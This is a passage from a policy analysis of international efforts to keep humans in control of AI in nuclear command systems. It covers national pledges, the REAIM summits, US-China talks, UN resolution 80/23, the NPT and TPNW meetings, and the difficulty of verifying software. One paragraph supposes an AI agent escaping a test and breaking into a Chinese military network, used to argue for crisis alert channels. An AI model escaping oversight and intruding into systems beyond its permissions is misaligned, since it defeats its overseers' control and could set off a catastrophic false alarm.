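| Israel | No known pledge | None | Nothing |
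| North Korea | No known pledge | None | Nothing |

The important difference is between promises about the decision to use nuclear weapons and promises about the actions that inform and execute it. A country could use software to merge all its satellite and radar data into one score, a language model to write the prime minister's summary, and a third program to draft the strike options. The prime minister would then read the summary, pick an option and give the order. India's statement and the sentence China agreed with the United States would both permit all of this, because a human made the decision.

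The broader wording would cover software too. Including "informing" would require a person to be responsible for the software's score and summary before they reach the prime minister, and including "executing" would bar an automated network from passing on a launch order that no person had approved. But the three Western governments did not promise to keep AI out of any of these steps. Britain's strategy applies "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", so the British government clearly thought such use was possible.

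The scope of the pledges also depends on the word "critical", which each government can interpret for itself. A government can decide, for example, that a program that ranks incoming reports is only a clerical aid. None of the governments has published a list of the actions it considers critical.

The American pledge is the best evidence that a pledge can outlast the leader who made it. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, but in May 2026 his administration told the other NPT parties that it would keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions "in all cases". The wording of the pledge did change, however. The 2022 review promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the President's decisions, while the 2026 report omits that phrase and refers to informing and executing the decisions themselves.

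The new version might be stricter, because officials can no longer exempt an action by calling it not critical, or it might instead be looser. The older text required a person at each critical step, so the software that merges the sensor data and the software that predicts Moscow's response would each need one. A Pentagon lawyer could now argue that a single officer who reads the finished briefing aloud satisfies the pledge. There is no sign that the drafters meant to weaken it. Both versions also cover decisions to end nuclear use, which most other governments do not mention.

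Russia's sentence is harder to interpret. It describes what Russia does now, without committing it to anything in future, and does not mention AI. Even Perimeter, which left the last decision to a small crew, would be compatible with a "decisive role" for humans. In a separate comment on a UN resolution, Russia called human control over AI-equipped weapons an important constraint. But it opposed writing phrases such as "meaningful human control", which Pakistan uses, into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them.

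China's white paper of November 2025 says that humans should take "the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" should be under human control to prevent unauthorised actions. However, a person can be responsible for a decision without having made it. The passage is also about weapons, which makes it hard to apply to software that analyses warning data. China's commitment on nuclear decisions specifically therefore comes from its 2024 statement with the United States.

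India's promise is one short clause in a statement by Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri to the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating forum in Geneva. It is still a useful change from the silence that Saalman encountered, because Indian journalists and Pakistani diplomats can now quote it back to officials in New Delhi.

In its comment, Pakistan supports a principle to which "some states" have committed themselves and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it, but does not quite make a promise about its own arsenal. It went further by endorsing the Seoul summit text. On paper, Pakistan has accepted a broader limit than India has, although neither has explained how its command system would comply.

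Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly promise to keep control of them. It could endorse a general statement that names no country, which is probably the most anyone can expect from it. North Korea has given no comparable assurance. Its 2022 law on automatic retaliation suggests the opposite policy, although "automatic" may not refer to a machine.

### The nuclear sentence at the military AI summits

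The sentence from the 2022 joint paper soon reappeared in a document meant for many more countries. In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. There, the US State Department published a draft Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The draft set out good practices for armed forces, including the promise of human control over actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions.

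The summit's outcome was a separate "call to action", a short, general text on using military AI responsibly. About 60 governments endorsed it, including the United States and China. The organisers had not invited Russia, which had invaded Ukraine a year earlier. The call to action did not contain the nuclear sentence, so China's endorsement in The Hague was not a pledge about nuclear weapons.

The final Political Declaration, which the State Department issued in November 2023, no longer included the sentence on nuclear weapons. Governments began to join that month, and more than 50 eventually endorsed it, including Britain and France but not China or Russia. The removal did not cancel the commitments of the three Western nuclear powers, which had already made the same promise elsewhere, but it meant that dozens of other governments endorsed rules for military AI that left out nuclear weapons.

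The United States probably dropped the sentence to make the declaration easier to join. Most of the governments it wanted to sign have no nuclear weapons, and a promise about how to control them would look strange coming from Denmark or Malawi. Some of their officials also dislike the principle itself because they fear it makes nuclear use sound legitimate. A pledge can disappear this way without anyone having to announce or defend a withdrawal. The change was visible only to people who compared the two versions, as Kimball did.

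The sentence reappeared in the "Blueprint for Action", the outcome of the second REAIM summit, held in Seoul in September 2024. The blueprint calls human control and involvement in these nuclear decisions "especially crucial". It adds that this is without prejudice to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons, which addressed at least part of the objection about legitimacy. About 60 governments endorsed the blueprint. The Arms Control Association counts the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan among them, so Pakistan became the first nuclear-armed state outside the Western alliance to accept the broader promise.

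China attended the Seoul summit but did not endorse the blueprint, possibly for several reasons. It may have objected to the sentence on nuclear weapons, since it had supported the text in The Hague, which had no such sentence. But the blueprint also covered many other subjects, from testing to oversight, and China accepted a narrower nuclear promise just two months later.

The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, went worse. Of the 85 governments present, 35 endorsed its outcome, including Britain and France but not the United States or China. Three months later, the Trump administration restated in its NPT report the US promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control, so its refusal to endorse the summit text should not be read as abandoning that promise. A government may reject a summit text because it dislikes the forum or the other 19 principles on the list, so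 its own nuclear policy is a better guide to its intentions.

Still, the loss of American support makes REAIM less useful for spreading the nuclear sentence. The summits cannot compel anyone to act. They are useful because officials from armed forces and foreign ministries meet to discuss a text that they can take home, and nuclear planners will be much less interested in a text that neither Washington nor Beijing has endorsed. The next summit may take place in Nairobi in April 2027, but the date is unconfirmed. Kenya helped to host the Seoul meeting, so it would at least know the wording that four nuclear-armed states once accepted.

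### From Lima to Shenzhen

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They agreed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and discussed being careful in developing military AI. Their statement covers only that decision, so it is narrower than the American policy of 2022. It is valuable because China, which had stayed out of the Western paper and the Seoul blueprint, accepted a specifically nuclear limit together with its main rival.

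Biden left office two months later, and there was little follow-up to the statement. In a July 2026 review, the Arms Control Association found no active discussions between the major nuclear-armed states on how to implement or enforce human control.

Talks on AI in general did resume. Xi told Trump at the White House in September 2026 that their countries could continue a dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse, according to the Chinese account reported in *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026). The two leaders agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November and took its name from Trump's preferred term for AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

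Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest description of the US-China AI dialogue's agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his hope that the dialogue would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The article's account of the speech includes nothing about nuclear weapons.

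The alert channel could matter for them anyway. It is a confidence-building measure, a step such as notification or data exchange that lowers suspicion without limiting weapons. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese communications network that serves missile units as well as ordinary forces. Officers in Beijing might mistake this for the start of an American attack on their nuclear command. A prompt call from Washington could prevent that mistake if the Americans had noticed the escape in time and the Chinese believed them. Neither government has said whether the channel would reach the officers who would need the message.

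Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, where Vladimir Putin joined them for the first summit of the three countries' leaders. News reports conflated several separate results.

| Text or account | On AI | On nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, Lima, November 2024 | Caution in developing military AI | Human control over the decision to use them |
| Bessent on the Trump and Xi meeting | Humans involved in military decisions; no autonomous AI for major military actions | No mention |
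| China's account of the same meeting | Xi says AI should always remain under human control | No mention |
| Declaration by Trump, Xi and Putin | No mention | A nuclear war must never be fought; a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks |

The claim that Trump and Xi reached an understanding on military AI comes from Bessent. He told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he also insisted that competition over the technology would not affect the agreement.

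A nuclear launch is a major military action, so the understanding would rule out a machine that launched by itself, but it is otherwise weaker than the Lima sentence. A human who is "involved" may do no more than press a button when told to, whereas "control" suggests that the person could refuse. Bessent's version also does not cover early warning or advice, because detecting a missile or recommending a response is not a military action. Bessent runs the Treasury, which has no role in nuclear command.

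China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not confirm an agreement on military AI. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The remark may be meant to cover weapons, but it would apply equally to AI in a chatbot or a power station. The only agreement the account records is to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Specialists normally use "strategic stability" to refer to the nuclear balance, but the account presents the plan as covering the relationship as a whole.

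The two accounts do not contradict each other. Bessent may have described a real exchange that Beijing preferred not to publish, or he may have presented a general remark by Xi as a firmer commitment than it was. Until China says more, it is safer to treat the understanding as an American report of a Chinese commitment than as a joint pledge. The Lima statement had stronger standing because both presidents affirmed the same sentence.

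Trump added to the uncertainty on 20 November by announcing that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He had resisted new rules as recently as September. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, notes that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them.

The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued has four short points, and the full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) does not mention AI. The last point reaffirms that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, a sentence that Reagan and Gorbachev made famous in 1985 and that all five nuclear-weapon states repeated in January 2022. It then commits the three countries to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Britain and France,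 which joined the 2022 statement, did not take part in this one.

A dialogue among the three countries with the largest nuclear arsenals is worth having, and China had been reluctant to join such talks a few years earlier. But the leaders set no timetable and announced no plans for arms-control negotiations, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply.

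Little has followed. Two days after the summit, a Reuters analysis, *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), found no details or date for the US-Chinese action plan. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, as of 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding on military AI would work.

The United States and China have a dialogue on AI, but its announced agenda leaves out nuclear weapons. They have also promised talks with Russia on nuclear risk, which so far leave out AI. Officials could raise the use of AI in nuclear weapons in either. The AI dialogue would be the easier place to start, because both countries already expect to discuss human control there and can build on their Lima statement, but Russia would be absent. The talks on nuclear risk would include Russia, which objects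 to the usual vocabulary.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are likely to take up much of their time. Neither would give anything up by repeating the sentence Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima, and doing so would make clear that the promise did not lapse when Biden left office. Adding the words "informing and executing" would achieve more, because China's promise would then also cover the software its leaders rely on before they decide.

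## The United Nations and the nuclear weapons treaties

Countries without nuclear weapons had no say in what Biden and Xi agreed in Lima, although a war started by a false alarm could kill their citizens too. At the United Nations and in the treaty meetings, they can propose limits on AI in nuclear operations, vote on them, and ask the nuclear-armed states to explain themselves. Their success in each forum depends on which countries belong to it and how it makes decisions.

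### Who sits where, and how they decide

| Forum | Members | How it decides | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly and its First Committee | All 193 UN members, including all nine nuclear-armed states | Majority vote | Campaigners watch, lobby delegates and speak at a set session |
| NPT review conference | About 190 parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states but not India, Pakistan or Israel; North Korea says it has left | Consensus | Campaigners attend open meetings, hold side events and have a session for speeches |
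| TPNW meetings | 75 parties, none of them nuclear-armed; other countries may observe | Consensus where possible, otherwise a vote | Campaigners and the Red Cross attend as observers and can speak |
| Conference on Disarmament | 65 countries, including all nine nuclear-armed states | Consensus, even on its programme of work | Campaigners can watch public sessions but have almost no other part |
| UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) | A research institute without member states | Takes no decisions for governments | Academics, companies and campaigners join its projects and events |

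Suppose Mexico wanted a rule against software that ranks nuclear strike options for a leader. The General Assembly could adopt it over the objections of all nine nuclear-armed states, but only as a recommendation. An NPT review conference could include the rule in a final document, which would carry more weight because the five nuclear-weapon states would have accepted it, but any party could block it. The TPNW's parties could adopt the rule easily, but it would have no practical effect because none of them has nuclear weapons.

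All nine nuclear-armed states could negotiate a treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which the General Assembly calls the "sole multilateral disarmament negotiating forum" (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). But the conference has not completed a treaty since the 1990s, because any member can stop it from starting work. UNIDIR could study how outsiders might tell whether a country was keeping the rule. The Security Council could make the rule binding on every UN member, but each of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto that.

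Requiring consensus can also weaken a text without blocking it. In November 2026 the members of a UN weapons convention agreed to work towards an accord on autonomous weapons by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

The First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security, is the easiest place to start. It debates and votes on draft resolutions each autumn. The full General Assembly then votes on them, usually in December, with much the same result. In 2025 the committee adopted 63 drafts, 49 of them by recorded vote. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation, supplies delegates with analysis during the session and publishes the votes and explanations afterwards. It complains that the committee has become a "resolution-generating machine"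 that passes repetitive texts every year.

### Resolution 80/23, clause by clause

Mexico led the Assembly's first attempt to address AI in NC3. It submitted the draft in October 2025 with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, according to the draft's library record, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Bolivia, Brazil and others joined later. Nuclear powers once tested weapons in Kazakhstan and Kiribati, and Mexico hosted the signing of the 1967 treaty that kept nuclear weapons out of Latin America. Mexico's foreign ministry said it was worried about programming mistakes, cyber failures and autonomous behaviour in the management of nuclear weapons, according to OKDiario's *Mexico achieves an unprecedented victory at the UN* (2026).

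The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is usually called resolution 80/23 and fills less than two pages. Its preamble states that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee that nobody uses them, and that reducing nuclear risks is no substitute for disarmament. Three of the four operative paragraphs include the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". Like the similar language in the Seoul blueprint, this wording answers the objection about legitimacy.

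The next part of the preamble lists the risks. AI could reduce human control, distort the information decision-makers receive and shorten their time to respond, especially near a decision to launch. It could also malfunction, give an intruder a way in, or produce hallucinations, which are false outputs that look convincing.

Two passages cite promises that governments have already made. The first takes note of the Lima statement by China and the United States and urges other countries to make similar declarations. The second takes note of the broader British and French promise on informing and executing decisions. It does not mention that the United States joined Britain and France in making that promise in a 2022 paper.

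The preamble ends with the potential benefits of AI, but mentions only those for disarmament, such as better verification. The omission of any benefit to nuclear command came up in the vote.

In the first operative paragraph, the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The demand is broader than the Lima statement because it covers the whole system. It names no countries, so it applies to all nine nuclear-armed states. But the Assembly did not define "control" or "oversight", and an officer watching a screen might count as oversight even if he had no time to question what it showed.

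The most specific request is in the second paragraph, where the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control, and to state that their systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. To operationalise the principle, a government would have to turn it into procedures. These might specify who checks the software that merges radar and satellite data, and what that person can do if the result looks wrong. No existing pledge is that detailed.

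The same paragraph also leaves governments several ways to avoid restrictions. It asks them to report on their measures to "relevant forums", but voluntarily and without prejudice to national security, so any of them can decline by citing secrecy. The request is addressed to "nuclear-weapon States", which lets India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea argue that it does not apply to them. Software that ranked strike options for the President would be acceptable, because it would not initiate the decision by itself.

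In the third paragraph, the Assembly stresses an "urgent need" for common understandings and confidence-building measures, but leaves existing disarmament bodies and treaty meetings to develop them within their own mandates. It creates no working group and sets no deadline. The fourth paragraph puts the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's next session, which began in September 2026.

### How the nuclear-armed states voted

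The First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. On 1 December 2025 the Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

The table compares their votes with those on resolution 80/58, a wider text about military AI that the Assembly adopted the same day. The reasons come from a summary by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

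| State | 80/23, on nuclear command | Reported reason | 80/58, on military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Ignores AI's possible benefits for NC3 | Against |
| Britain | Against | Same as the United States | Did not oppose or abstain |
| France | Against | Same as the United States | Did not oppose or abstain |
| Russia | Against | Premature until the nuclear-weapon states have discussed it | Against |
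| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear-weapon states | Did not oppose or abstain |
| India | Abstained | None reported | Did not oppose or abstain |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Omits risks outside NC3 and differences between countries' practices | Did not oppose or abstain |
| Israel | Against | None reported | Against |
| North Korea | Against | None reported | Against |

The Assembly asked only that humans stay in control of NC3, not that AI be removed from it, and all three Western powers had already promised to keep humans in control. They were right that the text does not mention any benefits of AI for NC3, but that seems a weak reason to vote against it. They may have cared more about stopping the Assembly from setting standards for their command systems. Britain and France did not oppose the wider resolution, so they apparently did not object to the Assembly discussing military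 AI in general.

Russia's argument would be stronger if the nuclear-weapon states were holding the discussion Russia wants them to have first. The risk dialogue that Trump, Xi and Putin announced in November could eventually become such a discussion, though without Britain and France.

Pakistan made the most substantial criticism. Much of the danger comes from outside NC3, for example from AI that helps a rival find mobile missile launchers. Pakistan has a smaller and poorer military than India and presumably worries about this a good deal. It also objected that the text overlooks differences in how countries manage their command systems and how much they disclose about them. A government that relies on secrecy to protect a small arsenal would find it harder to publish its procedures than the United States would.

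India does not seem to have rejected the principle by abstaining, since its government made its own promise of human control two months later. *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) finds the same basic conviction in that promise and in the resolution. India may have abstained to keep its options open. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, finds little sign that India will automate its nuclear command soon, but argues that "doctrinal rigidity" would be too risky for India while its rivals adopt AI.

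The vote only partly divided countries with nuclear weapons from countries without them, although both the Observer Research Foundation and RSIS describe it as that kind of split. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, which have no nuclear weapons, also voted against the resolution. China, India and Pakistan abstained, as did 41 countries without nuclear weapons, and 22 UN members did not vote. The resolution therefore had the support of 118 of the 184 countries without nuclear weapons, or about 64%.

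On the same day, the Assembly adopted a resolution supporting the TPNW by 119 votes to 45, with 12 abstentions. The resolution on AI received almost the same number of votes in favour but far fewer against. Many allies of the nuclear-armed states probably opposed the TPNW resolution and abstained on the AI one, which would make them the obvious countries for Mexico to win over with a revised text.

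Mexico had an opportunity to try in October and November 2026, because the subject was on the First Committee's agenda. A government still had to submit a draft resolution, and it is unconfirmed whether one did or what the vote was. The committee did vote on other nuclear texts that autumn. Jiji Press reported that a Japanese-led resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons passed by 150 to 7, with 25 abstentions. Resolution 80/23 provides for only one further session, so the subject could drop off the agenda without a successor resolution.

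### The wider talks on military AI

The Assembly had started a separate discussion of military AI a year earlier with resolution 79/239 of 24 December 2024. The First Committee had approved the draft by 165 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against and six abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a report collecting governments' views and listing the rules that various groups had proposed. The report was to focus on subjects other than autonomous weapons, which already had their own talks.

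The General Assembly then adopted Resolution 80/58 in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Its main result was a three-day meeting in Geneva for governments to discuss the Secretary-General's report. The proposal was modest, and only three countries opposed the paragraph that set up the talks when the First Committee voted on it separately, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

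The United States had voted for the 2024 resolution but opposed this one. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports the American delegation's objection that the text could lead to a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology". A three-day discussion seems to involve little centralised control, so the delegation was presumably objecting to what it thought the discussion might lead to.

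Governments and campaign groups took part in the Geneva meeting from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls it the first such gathering under UN auspices. Kimball judged the exchanges inconclusive, which is unsurprising because the Assembly had asked participants only to share their perspectives. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, which organised the meeting, had to send the First Committee a factual summary, which records what participants said without making recommendations.

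The breadth of this discussion is a drawback for anyone concerned with nuclear operations. "Military AI" includes logistics, surveillance and conventional targeting, and a government can discuss those for three days without mentioning its warning systems. But because of entanglement, rules for conventional sensors and networks could also affect nuclear command. Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan did not oppose this resolution, so it may be easier to discuss shared satellites and networks with them here than in explicitly nuclear talks.

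### The NPT conference of 2026

The NPT's latest review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed final document, the third failure in a row. Kimball blames the five nuclear-weapon states for forcing out every passage that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. The final draft would have committed them only to "constructive dialogue on the basis of mutual respect", described as something that might help later arms-control talks.

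The five also disagreed with one another. American delegates wanted to focus on China's nuclear build-up and said they had proposed multilateral talks on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. Kimball thought the offer could become an excuse for doing nothing, because it was so vague and talks among five countries with such different forces would be so complicated.

His account does not cover what the drafts contained about AI, so it does not show whether the five weakened any language on AI as they did the language on disarmament. It also does not identify the dispute that finally prevented agreement. Any language on AI failed along with the rest of the text. Under consensus, a government that accepted a paragraph on human control could still block it by objecting to a paragraph on something else.

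Disputes unrelated to AI can block agreement at NPT review conferences, which is a serious weakness of the treaty as a route to limits on AI. In 2022 Russia blocked the final document over its references to a Ukrainian nuclear power plant, and in 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected one over a proposed conference on the Middle East.

The national reports to the conference, which contain the American, Russian and French promises, remain public whether or not the parties agree on anything. Other parties can compare them with the next set of reports in about five years. India, Pakistan and Israel do not report because they never joined the treaty.

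### The TPNW conference of December 2026

The TPNW's first review conference met in New York for a week and adopted a declaration on 4 December 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026), the parties warned that AI and other new technologies in nuclear command and early warning could raise the risks of nuclear weapons. They called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. The declaration is more precise on this point than resolution 80/23, which does not name early warning.

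All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. The 147 countries that took part, more than voted for resolution 80/23, were the treaty's 75 parties, 26 countries that have signed but not ratified it, and 46 observers. But Japan and the members of NATO stayed away (Jiji Press, *核禁条約、再検討会議が閉幕*). Their absence matters because allies can raise questions about AI in American, British or French nuclear command that Austria or Mexico would struggle to get answered. Several NATO countries had sent observers to the treaty's first meeting in 2022.

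The rest of the declaration is hard for those allies to support. In it, the parties called nuclear deterrence a mistaken concept that threatens everyone's survival, and said that countries must immediately stop relying on nuclear weapons in their security doctrines. A NATO government could accept the sentence on AI but not these statements. Like the Rome Declaration, the declaration combines a request that nuclear-armed governments might grant with one they will refuse.

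Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference influenced the nuclear powers even though they did not attend. She pointed out that Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans a week earlier, and that France had just widened compensation for victims of its tests. The timing alone does not show that either government acted because of the conference. Even if both did, these measures address the harm from past tests and do not change how a warning centre uses AI.

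The parties will next meet in November 2028, with Indonesia chairing. Before then, they could work out what evidence of human control they would accept from a nuclear-armed state. The treaty already provides for such a state to disarm under inspection if it joins, but it might run AI-assisted warning systems for years while disarming.

### UNIDIR's new centre

UNIDIR has an advantage over all these forums because nobody has to win a vote there. In the summer of 2026 it set up a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, the UN's first permanent platform for the subject. UNIDIR's head, Robin Geiss, said in October that the centre had received money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News.

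If Geiss is right, the American and Russian governments helped to pay for a UN centre on military AI after voting against a UN resolution on the same subject. These positions are compatible because a research centre cannot impose rules on its donors. The funding shows that all five see some value in the work or in having a voice in it, but not that they will accept limits. The report does not give the amounts. An institute that depends on the five for money may hesitate to criticise them.

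The centre launched a forum in October to bring together governments, companies, academics and campaigners. Geiss was vague about what it would do, but he warned that the margin for human judgment was narrowing in nuclear operations too. He also said that AI was entering so many tasks, including early warning, that it was hard to identify the point at which people lose control. If the forum could help engineers and officers from rival countries identify that point, it would be doing something the General Assembly cannot.

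UNIDIR is also writing a framework for responsible behaviour by industry. It planned to consult defence companies, software developers, subcontractors and investors on voluntary guidelines based on international law and human rights. Including subcontractors and investors is sensible, because a model may pass through several firms before it reaches a military network.

The guidelines could make it easier for suppliers to refuse the same requests. Anthropic faced the Pentagon largely on its own when it rejected changes to its contract. If several companies had already accepted a common rule against supplying software that ranks nuclear options, the Pentagon would find it harder to punish one of them and buy from another. But UNIDIR has not announced any such rule, and a company that signed voluntary guidelines could still accept a contract allowing "any lawful use".

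### Rules for countries that have no nuclear weapons

Critics say these forums restrain only countries without nuclear weapons, which is nearly right as a description of their legal force. The NPT does place obligations on the five nuclear-weapon states, including a duty to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith, but it has no rule on AI.

RSIS replies that resolution 80/23 sets expectations for how states should behave, and takes the opposition of four nuclear-weapon states as a sign that they expect even a non-binding text to have an effect. That may be so, but their votes are weak evidence for it. The United States, Britain and France regularly demand votes on nuclear resolutions, so some of their opposition is habit. In 2025 they demanded votes on texts about reducing nuclear danger and the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons, among others.

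The evidence is stronger that the forums produce useful wording. The Assembly mostly borrowed its language on human control from the nuclear-armed states, but it added the request to "operationalize" that control. A legislator in London or Paris can now ask which procedures put the promise into practice, and quote a text that 118 governments supported. That question is harder to evade than a general one about whether humans remain in charge.

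The forums' texts require less reporting than has been claimed. Under resolution 80/23, reporting is voluntary. NPT parties have agreed to report on how they carry out the treaty, but they decide what to include about AI, and a government can meet expectations with one sentence. Even one sentence can be useful, though. Russia's public statement about the role of human judgment appears in one of these reports, and Russia publishes very little else on the subject.

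Recorded votes are also valuable, partly because they are awkward for governments. Britain will have to explain why it opposed a demand for something it had promised three years earlier. Anyone can see that the United States supported the 2024 resolution on military AI and then opposed its successor. If China moved from abstaining to voting in favour of a later text on nuclear command, that would be one of the few public signs that its position was changing.

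A resolution that only repeated the same demand every year would soon join the texts that Reaching Critical Will complains about. A successor to resolution 80/23 could instead name all nine nuclear-armed states and include one narrow question for them, such as whether their officers can see the raw sensor readings behind an AI-assisted warning. A government could answer that without revealing how its radars work, and other members would also learn something from a refusal.

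## Why international agreement is hard

The first obstacle to an international agreement, though probably not the worst, is defining AI. For example, a government that agreed to say whether its officers can see the raw readings behind an AI-assisted warning would have to decide which of its software counted as AI. Governments would also need a way to check each other's software, and several have strategic reasons to refuse even a limit that everyone could check.

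### Agreeing on the words

The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that governments had no agreed definitions or guidelines for the use of AI in nuclear operations. A definition of AI could cover the plume-recognition software of the 1970s, or only systems that learn from data. Each government will favour the definition that exempts the systems it already has.

The term "NC3" is no clearer. According to Su and colleagues, in China it refers mainly to the software of technical command systems, while the American definition covers everything from situational awareness and planning to the direction of forces. If both countries promised to keep language models out of NC3, using one to draft nuclear war plans in peacetime would break the promise under the American definition but perhaps not under the Chinese one. Each country could accuse the other of bad faith while keeping the promise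 as it understood it.

Since 2012, the Pentagon has defined "human in the loop" for weapons as requiring an operator to select and authorise each specific target. This definition suits a missile battery better than radar software, which has no target to authorise. For conventional weapons, Washington mostly avoids the word "control" and asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a looser standard than its own nuclear pledge. Britain says human involvement will vary with the weapon and the circumstances.

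Russia objects to the vocabulary of the debate. In its December 2024 comment to the United Nations, it rejected the term "meaningful human control", along with wording about how far people are involved, about control suited to the context, and about whether a system is reliable and its workings can be predicted, traced and explained, arguing that international law does not clearly define any of these terms. Russia accepts that the person who decides to use force is responsible for it, but says there are several ways to exercise control. In the same month the commander of its missile forces, Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, said that replacing a human in a decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", which leaves room for a later change of mind.

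Russia is right that nobody has defined these terms properly, but that is a weak reason to keep them out of an agreement. Negotiators can define them in the text, as American and Soviet negotiators did at great length in their missile treaties. Russia also benefits from the vagueness, since it can claim to keep humans in control without saying how.

The best way around the dispute is to describe functions without using the contested words. A 2024 UN report on autonomous weapons lists things an operator should be able to do, such as limiting the targets, area and duration of an attack, changing the mission, or switching the system off. Negotiators could write similar rules for nuclear operations. A rule such as "No program may generate or hold the codes that authenticate a launch order" needs no definition of AI and would apply equally to a 1970s program and a language model. A rule on officers'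 access to raw sensor readings could be written the same way.

Rules like these take longer to draft than a sentence about human control, and engineers may find ways round them. Some vagueness can also be harmless. The NPT has lasted more than half a century without defining "nuclear weapon". But diplomats rarely have to argue about whether an object is a nuclear weapon, whereas much military software would fall near the edge of any definition of AI.

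### Why missiles are easier to check than software

Verification, or checking that other parties keep an agreement, has mostly depended on objects that are large, few and slow to build. A missile silo takes months to dig, and satellites can photograph the work. New START, the last treaty to limit the American and Russian strategic arsenals, allowed each country to deploy up to 1,550 warheads. The two governments exchanged data on their missiles and bombers, and inspectors could visit bases up to 18 times a year to check the data. They could ask to see the front of a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design.

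Fujimoto and Benz point out that such methods, like the neutron detector for Soviet missiles, all rely on physical measurements, which trained experts can confirm independently. Software offers little to measure. Satellite photographs can show a data centre, but not whether the computers inside are ordering boots or ranking nuclear strike options. A tool for advising a president might also fit on a few machines in a decades-old bunker.

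If Russia allowed American inspectors into a command centre to confirm that no AI was recommending strikes, the inspectors would have to check that the program they were shown was the one in use. They could compare its digital fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, with that of the program on the working machine, but a match would not rule out a second program on another computer.

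The inspectors would then need to know what the program does. They could read ordinary code, given time, but a neural network consists of a huge set of numbers that no one can read that way. Researchers are trying to translate these numbers into concepts people understand, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that the methods are not yet mature enough to give evidence that AI experts everywhere would accept.

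Even a perfect inspection would go out of date quickly, because technicians could install different software the day the inspectors left, far faster than a state could build a new missile field. A ban on updates would prevent this, but it would also leave known security holes open in a system that everyone wants to protect from intruders.

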